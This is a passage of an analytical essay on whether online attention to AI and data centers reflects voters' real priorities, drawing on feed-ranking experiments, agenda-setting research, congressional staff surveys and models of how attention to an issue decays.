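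Participants did much better when they estimated how much those accounts posted. In the first study, they guessed that the accounts with toxic comments produced 38% of everything on Reddit, and the true figure was 33%. But they also guessed that those accounts made up 38% of all accounts. They apparently assumed that a group's share of posts matches its share of people, which leads to large errors when a few people write much of the content.

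The size of the error depends on the definition of toxic. The 3.1% figure counts accounts with comments that a classifier expected nine in ten people to find severely toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to five in ten, 33.1% of accounts qualified, and the average overestimate fell from 38 percentage points to 8. But participants seemed to understand the strict definition. In the second study, they were good at identifying which sample comments met it, yet all but eight of the 185 still guessed too high.

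Feeds may not be the main cause of this error. Participants who spent more time on Reddit or other social media were no less accurate than those who spent less. If angry feeds caused the error, heavy users should have made worse guesses. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups in general, perhaps because they hedge uncertain guesses towards the middle. News coverage of online abuse could lead people who never use Reddit to make the same error.

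Readers can also misjudge individual posts. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Brady and others on readers who see more moral outrage in posts than is there, which leads them to overestimate hostility between groups. Such readers would overestimate anger even if their feed were perfectly representative. This misreading might also have affected the anger ratings in the Twitter audit, but the results were similar when a language model labelled the same tweets.

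Experiments that assign people to different feeds can show whether ranking causes misperception. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four such studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's side, and participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things. Some said they intended to post more of them as a result. A ranking system designed to bridge political divides reduced these posts but led participants to underestimate how normal some of them were. People seem to judge norms partly by what their feed contains, so a feed can also make the public look calmer than it is.

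On Bluesky, where participants used a real platform, the results were less tidy. People with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party, as the researchers expected. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but in an unexpected direction. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady suggests that they had seen other users push back against those posts and concluded that people disapproved. (The university's announcement quotes him describing the opposite error, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the result was a surprise.)

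Brady's explanation implies that readers notice arguments as well as the number of posts. Someone who sees a post attacking a data center followed by fifty objections may conclude that the town is divided or that the poster is an outlier. They might still overestimate how much the town cares, because posts on both sides add to the impression that everyone is talking about it.

### Whether feeds change what people think

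Readers can misjudge others without changing their own views. The largest early experiments took place during the 2020 election, when academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change substantially altered the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect.

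Later experiments that targeted particular kinds of posts found small effects. In a ten-day study during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for the last seven days. Some participants saw 91% fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes than a control group, and others saw 23% more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group's feelings towards the other party became about 2.1 degrees warmer and the second group's about 2.5 degrees colder. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but that effect was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards.

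Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. They used a browser extension to try five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, most of them designed to promote constructive posts. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They did not change people's estimates of how much others supported partisan violence. Those estimates are a direct measure of misperception, so the result counts against the idea that a better feed will readily correct people's beliefs about each other. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

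An experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), may help explain why the Meta studies found nothing. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who had chosen the chronological feed and were switched to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Users who were switched the other way did not change their priorities.

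The reason seems to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they turned the ranking off. Turning off an algorithm may therefore reveal little about how it affected people when they first used it. The experiment found no effect on party identification or polarisation in either direction.

For the AI backlash, the effect on priorities is the most interesting of these results because it suggests that a feed can change which issues people care about without changing their party. But the estimate is uncertain. It comes from about 1,200 people who had opted out of X's default feed, and the true effect could plausibly be between 0.7 and 8.7 percentage points.

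Comments can affect attitudes too. In a survey experiment that accompanied their Facebook study, Donati and Song found that opposing comments made readers' views on racial justice less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Readers may have found the comments persuasive or taken them as a sign of what other people thought. Either way, a few commenters influenced people who would never have commented.

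### Applying the findings to AI

These experiments were about party politics and racial justice, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. The best evidence on AI itself concerns engagement. In Koyama and colleagues' Reddit data on data centers, hostile posts averaged roughly three times as many comments as favourable ones. That fits the idea that opposition attracts replies, but a few dramatic news stories accounted for the busiest threads, and a post can oppose a data center without being angry.

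Engagement ranking probably also favours angry posts about AI, because Milli and colleagues found more anger across all the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, not only the political ones. The findings on partisan hostility apply less readily to AI, because opposition to data centers comes from both parties and usually targets companies and officials rather than the other party's voters. A complaint about a technology firm may not provoke the replies that an insult to Republicans or Democrats does.

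Ranking can favour enthusiasts of AI instead of its critics. A person who watches videos of impressive new AI products to the end will probably be shown more of them, and may come to overestimate public excitement about AI. In the Twitter audit, the ranked tweets made readers slightly happier as well as angrier.

The effect on political posts may matter more. As AI became a subject of campaigns and county hearings in 2026, posts about it presumably got whatever advantage ranked feeds give political posts. That would have made AI more prominent online even if people wrote about it no more often, and reporters and legislative staff saw some of the same feeds.

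Readers probably misjudge how much AI matters to voters more than they misjudge how popular it is. AI is among the top two issues for 6% of registered voters. A reader who overestimated that share as badly as Lee's participants overestimated the share of toxic posters would put it at around 40%.

A direct test would randomly assign people feeds with either many or few posts about AI, then ask them what share of voters consider AI the country's main problem. If the group that saw many posts guessed much higher, the feed would be causing at least part of the error. If both groups guessed equally high, the more likely cause would be people's general tendency to overestimate the size of small groups, and changing the feed would do little to correct the error.

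## Whether online attention moves news, politicians and the public

Reporters and legislative staff also read social media feeds. A reporter who sees a long argument about a data center may write a story about it, and a member of Congress may then issue a statement. Denise, the hospital receptionist, may hear about both on the local news. In this way, a few prolific posters could make AI seem more important to voters who never read their posts.

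News stories can also drive online attention by giving people something to post about, and politicians can start arguments that their followers continue. A single event, such as a jump in electricity prices, can set off posts, stories and speeches at the same time. A surge of online argument about AI is an early warning if posts come first and change what others do, but if posts mostly follow the news, counting them adds little to what a newspaper archive already shows.

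Researchers have good evidence that news coverage causes posting, and reasonable evidence that politicians follow their most engaged supporters. They have much less evidence that posting changes what ordinary voters consider important.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people think are important, not which side they take. The idea comes from a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, which found that the issues voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered important during the 1968 presidential campaign closely matched those the news media had emphasised. Other researchers then made the same comparison over longer periods. Across the 1960s, the correlation between news magazines' coverage of issues and answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match.

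A correlation like that does not show whether coverage caused the concern. Suppose a state's newspapers triple their coverage of data centers over six months, and the share of residents who name them as the main problem rises from 1% to 3%. The coverage may have alarmed people. Editors may instead have noticed that readers were clicking on such stories and commissioned more of them, or the local utility may have raised its rates, prompting both the coverage and the concern. The explanation matters for forecasting, because concern that depends on coverage should fade when reporters move on, whereas concern about high rates could last as long as the rates do.

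Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) say the evidence from scores of later studies is mixed but on the whole supports a link that is often causal. The link is strongest for issues that do not directly affect most people's lives, such as foreign policy and government scandals. People can learn about other issues, such as rising grocery prices, from their own experience.

People have direct experience of some of the problems they blame on AI, but not all of them. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people's views on it must come from the media or from other people. People do see their electricity bills every month, but they can't tell from the bill why it went up. News coverage may have little effect on how much they worry about the bill but a large effect on whether they blame data centers for it.

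### An experiment with real news stories

The surest way to find out whether news coverage causes public discussion is to randomize when outlets cover a subject. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which joined the main experiment. For each trial, the researchers chose a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and a group of two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the outlets to publish their stories. In the other week, the outlets behaved as usual.

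Between October 2014 and March 2016, King and his colleagues ran 35 trials in which they chose at random which of two weeks the stories would run. Public interest and outside events therefore could not explain a consistent difference in posting between the two weeks. On the first day, the stories increased Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect shrank over the following days and was roughly zero by the sixth.

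The total came to about 13,000 extra posts over a week, an increase of 10.4% on the whole week's volume. The study's headline figure is 62.7% because it compares the week's extra posts with the volume of a single average day. An increase of 10.4% is a lot for about three small outlets publishing one article each. Larger outlets may have much larger effects. In an informal comparison without random assignment, posts about water quality rose by more than 300% for a day after a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water. The experiment mostly covered quiet news weeks, so the same stories might have had a different effect in a busy one.

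The stories also brought new people into the discussion. On the first day, the number of people posting about the policy area rose by 23.9%, or about 3,300 people. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and for users with many and few followers.

This makes new authors a less reliable sign that concern about AI is spreading. A few news stories can bring in thousands of people who stop posting within a week. New authors are better evidence of wider concern if they keep writing about data centers after the coverage ends.

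The articles shifted the balance of opinion in posts by 2.3 percentage points towards the side they favoured. Readers may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed may have been more inclined to post. King and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they considered important, so the experiment supports only the first half of the agenda-setting argument, that coverage gets people talking. It doesn't show that coverage changes the priorities of people who read without posting.

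### Whom members of Congress follow

Researchers cannot easily assign the public to care about an issue, so work on politicians mostly relies on timing. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, collected about 650,000 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014. They compared these with tweets from four groups of American users:

- **The general public:** about 25,000 users chosen at random.
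- **The attentive public:** 10,000 users who followed at least one of five major news outlets.
- **Democratic supporters:** 10,000 users who followed at least three Democratic members of Congress and no Republicans.
- **Republican supporters:** 10,000 users who followed at least three Republican members and no Democrats.

Software sorted the tweets by topic, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, including the minimum wage, gun violence and Ebola. They then estimated how well each group's attention to an issue predicted what the others would discuss next. With only Congress and one group of users, the model would look like this:

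C(t) = a + Σ bₚ C(t − p) + Σ gₚ G(t − p) + error, for p = 1 to 7 days

C(t) is Congress's attention to an issue on day t, based on the issue's share of tweets, and G(t) is the group's attention. The constant *a* allows for some issues usually getting more attention than others. The *b* terms account for momentum, since members who discussed an issue yesterday will probably discuss it today. If the *g* terms are positive, the group's earlier attention helps predict what Congress discusses after allowing for momentum. Swapping C and G shows how well Congress predicts the group. The full model included all the groups at once, along with 36 large media outlets.

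The table shows the predicted effect on members of Congress when a group's attention to an issue rises by 10 percentage points for one day. Each figure is their total extra attention to the issue over the next 15 days, in percentage points.

| Group whose attention rises | Response of Democrats in Congress | Response of Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | 3 | 2 |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 | about 3 |
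| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Members of Congress from both parties followed their own supporters most and the general public least, and they followed more than they led. When members raised their attention by the same amount, Republican supporters responded by only 0.75 to 1.25 points. But members talk about politics far more than most users do, so large shifts in attention are more likely to start with them.

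Barberá and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of politicians responding to the general public, but their estimates suggest a smaller response rather than a negligible one. A given rise in the general public's attention predicted half to two thirds of the response that a party's own supporters got. The bigger obstacle to the public's influence is that ordinary users almost never shift 10% of their attention to a political issue, because they mostly tweet about other things. Members of Congress might respond to ordinary users if they tweeted more about politics.

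Shifts in news outlets' attention predicted later shifts in the attention of both politicians and the public more strongly than the reverse. The outlets followed party supporters more than they followed Congress. Engaged supporters could therefore reach politicians both directly and through the news.

Timing can mislead, though. Suppose a vote on data centers is scheduled for Tuesday. Activists start posting the Friday before, and members of Congress post on the day of the vote. The activists would appear to lead, even though both groups were responding to the vote. Barberá and colleagues accept this and call their analysis descriptive rather than causal. They also measured what members discussed, which is much easier to change than how they vote. Their data are more than a decade old, from before AI was a significant partisan or electoral issue.

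Similar research elsewhere has found less of a pattern. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) compared 2.78 million Swiss newspaper articles with tweets by parties and politicians in 2018 and 2019. On the four issues studied, the newspapers, parties and politicians influenced one another, and none led overall. The exception was the environment, where the parties' tweets predicted newspaper coverage better than coverage predicted the tweets, by about two percentage points. In the United States, *The Dynamics of Public Attention* examined 29 political issues in 2012 and also found that influence between traditional and social media ran in both directions.

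Visible activism seems to affect legislatures less than broad public concern does. In four Western democracies over almost 40 years, legislators' attention responded to the priorities people gave in surveys, but protest rarely had a direct effect. Protests against data centers may therefore do little to move national legislatures, though the finding may not apply to a county board deciding on one permit.

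### Journalists who treat posts as public opinion

If politicians take cues from the news, it matters where reporters get their own cues. *Watching the Democratic debate tonight* (McGregor, 2019) analyzes 385 news stories about the 2016 presidential election that used social media to represent public opinion. Nearly three quarters of them used posts, or figures such as the number of mentions, to show which candidate was ahead or behind.

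McGregor also interviewed 18 journalists who had written such stories. Many began with a theory about a candidate and then looked for posts to illustrate it. They found these posts in their own timelines, although journalists mostly follow other journalists. Several also used Dataminr, a service that flags tweets that are getting attention, to help decide what to cover. According to McGregor's *Social Media as Public Opinion*, the journalists worried about relying too much on Dataminr alerts and on their own carefully chosen feeds.

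McGregor selected stories that used social media as evidence of opinion, so her figures do not show how common the practice was in political news overall. But reporters seem to take tweets seriously. In an experiment by McGregor and Molyneux, which Gilardi and colleagues cite, journalists judged tweets to be as newsworthy as Associated Press headlines.

Tweets may influence journalists' views of public opinion even when the journalists know that tweets are unrepresentative. Beckers and Strikovic (2026), in *From the Streets to the Tweets*, ran a survey experiment with 143 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The journalists considered opinion polls more representative than Twitter, yet a selection of citizens' tweets influenced their estimates of public opinion more than any other source tested, especially on softer news topics. This may be because a vivid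 complaint is easier to remember than a percentage.

Readers are open to the same influence. In *‘Vox Twitterati’*, Ross and Dumitrescu gave people balanced British news articles to read about a new highway and about combining health and social care. Adding tweets below an article significantly changed what readers thought the public wanted. Denise could therefore misjudge public opinion about a data center without using X, if the local paper ends its story with four angry tweets.

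News coverage can also give posts an audience they never had online. Many more people heard that suspected Chinese accounts were stirring up anger about data centers than saw the accounts' posts.

Campaign professionals use social media much as reporters do. McGregor, in *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, interviewed 13 of them from the 2016 presidential campaigns and found that they used social media to understand the public. A campaign that sees an argument on X and then reads about it in the news may count the same few users twice.

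### What politicians believe about their voters

Politicians have other sources, including polls, letters, town halls and lobbyists, and may give online posts little weight. Barberá and colleagues cite surveys in which politicians said they paid some attention to constituents' messages on social media, but less than to other forms of contact. These other sources can also give an inaccurate picture.

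*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine issues. State legislative politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, with Republicans accounting for much of the error.

Their advisers in Washington did little better. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) studied the senior staff who help to set members' agendas. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, they asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 congressional offices to estimate local support for five proposals, including the repeal of Obamacare. The estimates were far off, and staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information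 had more distorted views of what constituents wanted.

The bias also appears outside the United States. When researchers later interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, most overestimated how conservative the public was. Officials also tend to assume that voters agree with them. Encouraging officials to avoid this assumption made them less likely to overestimate support for policies they favoured, but no better at identifying which side had the majority.

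These errors concern voters' opinions on issues rather than how important voters think those issues are. A legislator might know that voters care most about prices and still be wrong about what they want done about them. The research points to interest groups and officials' own views as causes of the errors, and gives little reason to think that social media is one.

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, uses interviews and a survey of staff to show that congressional offices respond to incoming messages but also often ask stakeholders for their views. On AI, the stakeholders an office consults could influence it more than social media does. If staff learn about data centers mainly from the companies that want to build them, they may underestimate local opposition even while people on X overestimate its importance. An office that hears mostly from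 campaigners could overestimate the opposition.

### What congressional staff thought about AI

An April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff partly tests whether they mistook online attention to an issue for its importance to voters. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, and LSG, a public affairs firm, asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in deciding how to vote that November. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 74% chose the economy. Only 6% chose AI and data centers, compared with an average of about 29% per option. Democrats (7%) and Republicans (5%) differed little on AI.

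The staff were broadly right. When pollsters asked registered voters for their own top two issues a month or two later, 6% included AI. The match with the staff figure is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of staff who expected AI to be among the country's top three issues.

A staff member who believed that a fifth of voters ranked AI among their top issues would badly overestimate the first figure, but would probably still choose inflation, the economy and health care, and so would not add to the second. The survey therefore suggests only that few staff thought AI would rival the cost of living in November. It does not show how many overestimated AI's importance to a lesser degree.

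Health care was a top issue for 55% of Democratic staff and 20% of Republican staff, which shows that they were not simply reading the same polls. Each side may have been thinking of its own voters or its own campaign message. That gap makes their agreement on AI more striking. Apparently, neither party's staff saw AI as the issue that would decide the election.

Some concern about AI may also have been counted under other categories. Fourteen percent chose energy, and a staff member who expected anger over data centers and electricity bills could reasonably have chosen energy or the cost of living instead of AI. Staff might also have answered differently in September, because opposition to local data centers rose between the winter and the summer of 2026.

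Staff beliefs about voters' priorities are also a poor guide to what politicians will talk about. Candidates of both parties campaigned against data centers in 2026, without any sign that most voters ranked the subject highly. Politicians may take up an issue to please engaged supporters, as Barberá's results would suggest, or because an opponent is attacking them over it. They also risk little by opposing an unpopular project when few voters would punish them for it. Online attention can thus put AI on the political agenda even if everyone involved knows that most voters have other priorities.

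### When online attention predicts wider concern

Surveys and social media posts give what Zhang (2021) calls two versions of the public agenda, which often resemble each other. Barberá and colleagues justify using tweets partly by citing earlier work that found a high correlation between the issues people discussed on social media and their answers to the "most important problem" survey question. But two rankings can correlate highly across dozens of issues and still differ widely on one. If people both post and worry most about the economy, health care and immigration, the rankings will match well even if AI is near the top of one and near the bottom of the other.

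Online attention to AI has been a better guide to whether voters' concern is rising or falling than to how high it is. Someone reading a social media feed in 2025 would have guessed correctly that AI was becoming more important to voters, but would not have guessed that it would still rank low in the Blue Rose Research survey in January 2026.

The rise in posting may not have caused the rise in concern. Electricity prices also went up in 2025, companies announced more data centers, and reporters wrote more about them. Google searches and Reddit posts about data centers rose at about the same time, so it is unclear which rose first. People who had never seen a post could have learned about a project from a neighbour or a yard sign.

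Polls are too imprecise and infrequent to show whether online attention changes voters' priorities in the short run. If 1% of people name AI as the main problem in one poll of 1,000 and 2% do so in the next, concern appears to have doubled, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Pollsters also usually ask the question monthly, whereas the burst of posts that King and colleagues produced lasted less than a week. Polls therefore might not distinguish an online surge that briefly changed voters' priorities from one that had no effect.

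A longer surge is more informative. In Barberá's model, a one-day rise in Democratic supporters' attention predicted about 3 points of extra attention from Democrats in Congress, and a permanent rise of the same size predicted about 7. Weeks of discussion also give reporters and party organisations time to take up a subject and bring it to people who do not use the platform. In Switzerland, only about 15% of people surveyed in the 2019 election campaign followed political news on social media, while more than half followed it in newspapers, so posts could reach most of the electorate only indirectly.

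Personal experience probably matters more than online attention for whether concern lasts. In one county, a video about a distant data center might get a million views and fill the local forum for a week, although nobody plans to build one nearby. In another, a utility might raise its rates to pay for a new data center while hardly anyone posts about it. AI is more likely to become a voting issue in the second county, provided that residents learn why their bills went up, but a forecaster counting posts would expect it to become one in the first.

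## How attention to an issue rises and falls

Online interest in a video about a data center may be mostly gone within two weeks. Public concern about a national problem can fade too, but usually over years. Online attention drops after almost every burst, including bursts about problems that people go on caring about. A drop in posts about AI after a bad week for the industry therefore does not by itself show that voters have moved on.

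### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public concern fades is *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972). Anthony Downs, an American economist, argued that the public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is important and nobody has solved it. He thought that most such problems go through five stages, almost always in this order:

1. Pre-problem: a bad situation exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
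2. Alarmed discovery: often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed, and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and that large groups would have to give up something they value.
4. Decline: some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually causing alarm.
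5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government created at the peak usually survive.

AI was arguably in the pre-problem stage in 2023, when researchers and chief executives warned of extinction but few voters treated AI as a priority. By the summer of 2026, with protests at a state capitol and calls for a national halt to data center construction, it looked closer to the alarmed discovery stage.

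The AI backlash does not fit Downs's cycle exactly. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, but data center projects were multiplying just as Americans began to object to them. The early enthusiasm he described was confidence that society could fix the problem, whereas Americans were first excited about AI itself, before what Fortune calls its "fall from grace".

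Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He wrote that the problems that do generally have three characteristics. Most people suffer from them much less than some minority does. The arrangements that cause the suffering also significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problems are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are.

### Whether AI meets Downs's conditions

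Whether most people suffer from AI depends on what counts as suffering. Downs had in mind problems such as poverty and unemployment, which affected millions of Americans but usually less than 15% of the population. Presumably far fewer people live beside a data center.

Electricity bills could take AI past 15%. Utilities requested more than $30 billion in rate increases in 2025, affecting 81 million Americans, nearly a quarter of the population. Fortune reports that power bills have risen 40% since 2021. Data centers account for only part of the increase, because the cost of upgrading and managing an outdated grid was pushing up bills long before the AI boom.

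People's beliefs about what drives their electricity bills may matter as much as the true cause. Downs reasoned that people keep paying attention to a problem if they suffer from it directly. If Denise, the hospital receptionist, blames data centers for her bill, she has a reason to think about AI every month, whether or not she is right. In January 2026, 38% of American adults said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026). A quarter of adults in the same survey had heard nothing about data centers, so about half of those who had heard of them took this view.

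AI fits the condition about benefits better. Technology companies and their investors profit from data centers, local governments tax them, and many people use the products that run on them. In the Pew survey, more adults thought data centers were good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%). Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and traffic jams but which millions of Americans want to keep driving. Similarly, residents who oppose a data center may still use chatbots.

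However, a county that rejects a data center gives up some possible jobs and tax revenue but does not lose access to AI, because the company can build somewhere else. Downs expected public interest to decline as people realised the cost of solving a problem. In local disputes, that realisation may therefore come late or not at all. It would probably come sooner if Congress halted construction nationally and AI services became more expensive as a result.

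It is harder to say whether AI will stay exciting. Downs pointed out that public interest in the causes of big-city riots fell sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. AI has so far produced a steady supply of new products, lawsuits and strange failures. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* describes an analysis of 24,910 posts that reached the top ten on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, between January 2019 and August 2025. Interest in AI rose roughly tenfold over that period, so the forum's users had apparently not tired of the subject, even though they had been reading about it for longer than most people.

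People can be excited about AI without paying attention to it as a problem. An impressive new product could distract them from their complaints, and a finished data center may stop drawing attention because it looks the same every day. Search figures also don't separate concern from other kinds of interest. In late November 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Busca por 'data center' dispara 170% no Google* (2026) reported a 170% jump in Google searches for "data center" as experts warned about environmental damage. Some of the people searching may have been worried, while others may have wanted to know what a data center was or how to apply for a job at one.

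AI therefore fits the condition about benefits fairly well and the other two only in part. This is little help in forecasting, because Downs required a problem to have these characteristics only "to some degree" and set no time limit for the decline. A defender of the theory could say in 2030 that attention to AI had faded as expected, or that the issue was still in the second stage.

### How fast a burst of attention fades

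After a single event, online attention often falls by about the same percentage each day. This is called exponential decay. The attention half-life is the time it takes for posting or coverage to fall to half its level. If A₀ is the number of posts on the peak day and h is the half-life in days, the number of posts t days later is:

A(t) = A₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose posts about a chatbot scandal peak at 100,000 a day and then decline with a half-life of three days. There are 50,000 posts on the third day after the peak and 25,000 on the sixth. On the fourteenth day there are 100,000 × (1/2)^(14/3), or about 3,900, which is 96% below the peak. Half of all the posts from the peak onwards appear in the first three days.

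Real bursts of attention can fade even faster. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) examined views of English Wikipedia articles after earthquakes, plane crashes, terrorist attacks, mass murders and the deaths of notable people. In all five categories, the initial decay rate was typically around 0.4 a day, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 days.

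If the scandal kept fading at the same rate, it would draw only about 100 posts a day after a month and almost none after two. In practice, some attention usually lasts much longer. Candia and colleagues explain this by dividing attention into two parts. One comes from people talking about an event, and the other from records such as books, articles and archives, which people go on consulting after the conversation has ended. *How to Understand Behavioral Patterns in Big Data* gives their formula as:

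S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

S(t) is the total attention at time t, and N is the attention at the start, when all of it comes from conversation. Conversation dies away at rate p and turns into lasting records at rate r, so it shrinks at the combined rate p + r. Attention to the records fades at rate q. The e^(−(p + r)t) term falls quickly and, if q is small, the e^(−qt) term falls slowly, so the curve drops steeply and then flattens out.

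The table compares the two models for the scandal. In the two-speed version, conversation still has a half-life of three days, but it turns into records at a rate of 1% a day, and attention to those records has a half-life of six months. These values are invented.

| Days after the peak | Posts a day, one speed | Posts a day, two speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 52,000 |
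| 14 | 3,900 | 7,900 |
| 30 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 90 | 0 | 3,100 |

In the first few days, it would be almost impossible to tell which pattern the scandal was following. After a month, the two-speed model predicts about 40 times as many posts as the other, so the early fall is a poor guide to how much attention will remain.

Candia and colleagues fitted their model to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies, over years rather than days. Igarashi and colleagues argue that the model does not suit daily changes, and propose a slow phase in which the decline keeps slowing. In their data, this phase took over 10 or 11 days after the peak. At the typical rate, the slow part would then take about three months to halve. But their formula fitted the page views only slightly better than a two-speed exponential in four of the five categories, and slightly worse for mass murders, so the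 evidence for two phases is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

The size of the rise and fall also depends on the medium. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* tracked mentions of 2,362 people after their deaths. On average, mentions rose by about 9,400% in the news and about 28,000% on Twitter, then dropped steeply for a month before levelling off.

### Why topics now come and go faster

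Bursts of attention on social media have also become shorter. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) used about 43 billion tweets to track the world's 50 most popular hashtags hour by hour. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked at about the same level as before, but they rose and fell faster.

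The researchers found similar acceleration in Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema ticket sales and the phrases used in books over a century. They did not find it in visits to Wikipedia pages or citations of scientific papers, perhaps because people use these more to find information than to keep up with what is popular.

Their explanation is that topics compete for a limited amount of attention. Leaving out some constants, their model looks like this:

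growth rate of a topic = r × (1 − recent posts about it − c × posts about other topics)

The rate r measures how quickly people produce posts, and c measures how strongly topics compete. A new topic grows as people imitate each other, until there are so many recent posts about it that people get bored and something newer replaces it. When people produce and read posts faster, they get bored sooner. But only recent posts contribute to boredom, so a topic can return after people have had a break from it.

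A hashtag's lifespan is therefore a bad measure of concern. An AI hashtag that disappears after 12 hours may have lasted as long as popular hashtags usually do, whatever people think about AI. The data end by 2018, so turnover on today's platforms could be faster or slower.

### Short bursts and slow trends

Concern about an issue can rise slowly even though each burst of posts about it fades within weeks. One way to explain this is to treat the posts on a given day as a steady level plus whatever remains of recent bursts.

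Suppose people normally write 2,000 posts a day about AI in January, and this baseline grows by 10% a month, reaching about 6,300 a year later. Every two months or so, an event adds a burst of posts that peaks at 100,000 a day and has a half-life of three days. After a burst in the first January, posts fall from 102,000 a day to about 5,900 in two weeks, a drop of 94%. After a burst the following January, they fall from 106,300 to about 10,200, a drop of 90%. Someone watching either burst would conclude that people had lost interest, although the baseline more than tripled over the year. Comparing quiet weeks, about a month after each peak, makes the growth much easier to see.

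The American argument about AI has involved many separate events, including the Senate vote on state AI laws in July 2025, the parents' testimony about chatbots that September, the Utah protest in May 2026 and X's announcement about suspected Chinese bots that August. Each of these was probably a major subject for days rather than months. Measures that change more slowly rose over the same period, including AI's importance to voters in the Blue Rose Research survey and opposition to local data centers in the Annenberg surveys.

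The slower measures can keep rising partly because different events reach different people. A parent who worries about chatbots may have ignored the Senate vote, and a homeowner may notice AI only when a company wants to build nearby. Some people who join the argument during a burst also stay interested, and Igarashi and colleagues account for this by separating readers with a temporary interest from those with a long-term one in their model. The causes of concern can also outlast the posts. A data center still uses electricity, and residents still pay their electricity bills, after the hashtag about it has disappeared.

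If technology companies announce twice as many projects, there may be twice as many bursts of attention even though the public cares no more than before. The steady level of attention between bursts can also rise because a few committed opponents are posting more often, so it helps to count authors as well as posts in quiet weeks.

### What environmental concern left behind

Downs developed his theory with the environment in mind, but the history of that issue is the best reason to doubt that an issue loses its political importance when attention falls. In 1965, when Gallup asked Americans which three of ten national problems the government should give the most attention, 17% chose reducing air and water pollution. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% did, according to a late-1970s article in Resources, an environmental policy magazine.

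Over the next few years, people largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked them to name problems without giving them a list, as Downs's theory would predict. But when Harris, another polling firm, asked about pollution directly, the share calling air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976.

*Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (National Academies, 1996) summarises work by the sociologist Robert Cameron Mitchell, who distinguished the salience of an issue from the strength of people's opinion about it, which includes how committed they are to solving it. The salience of pollution fell while opinion about it stayed strong.

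The burst of concern also produced lasting organisations and laws. Congress passed strong environmental laws, and governments spent billions of dollars on pollution control. *The environmental movement and its critics* describes how voluntary associations multiplied and grew, and how environmental lawsuits became common. The associations could keep working without the whole public's attention. Power Line, a conservative blog very hostile to environmentalism, complains that environmental law and the momentum of the Environmental Protection Agency will keep the movement going for a long time.

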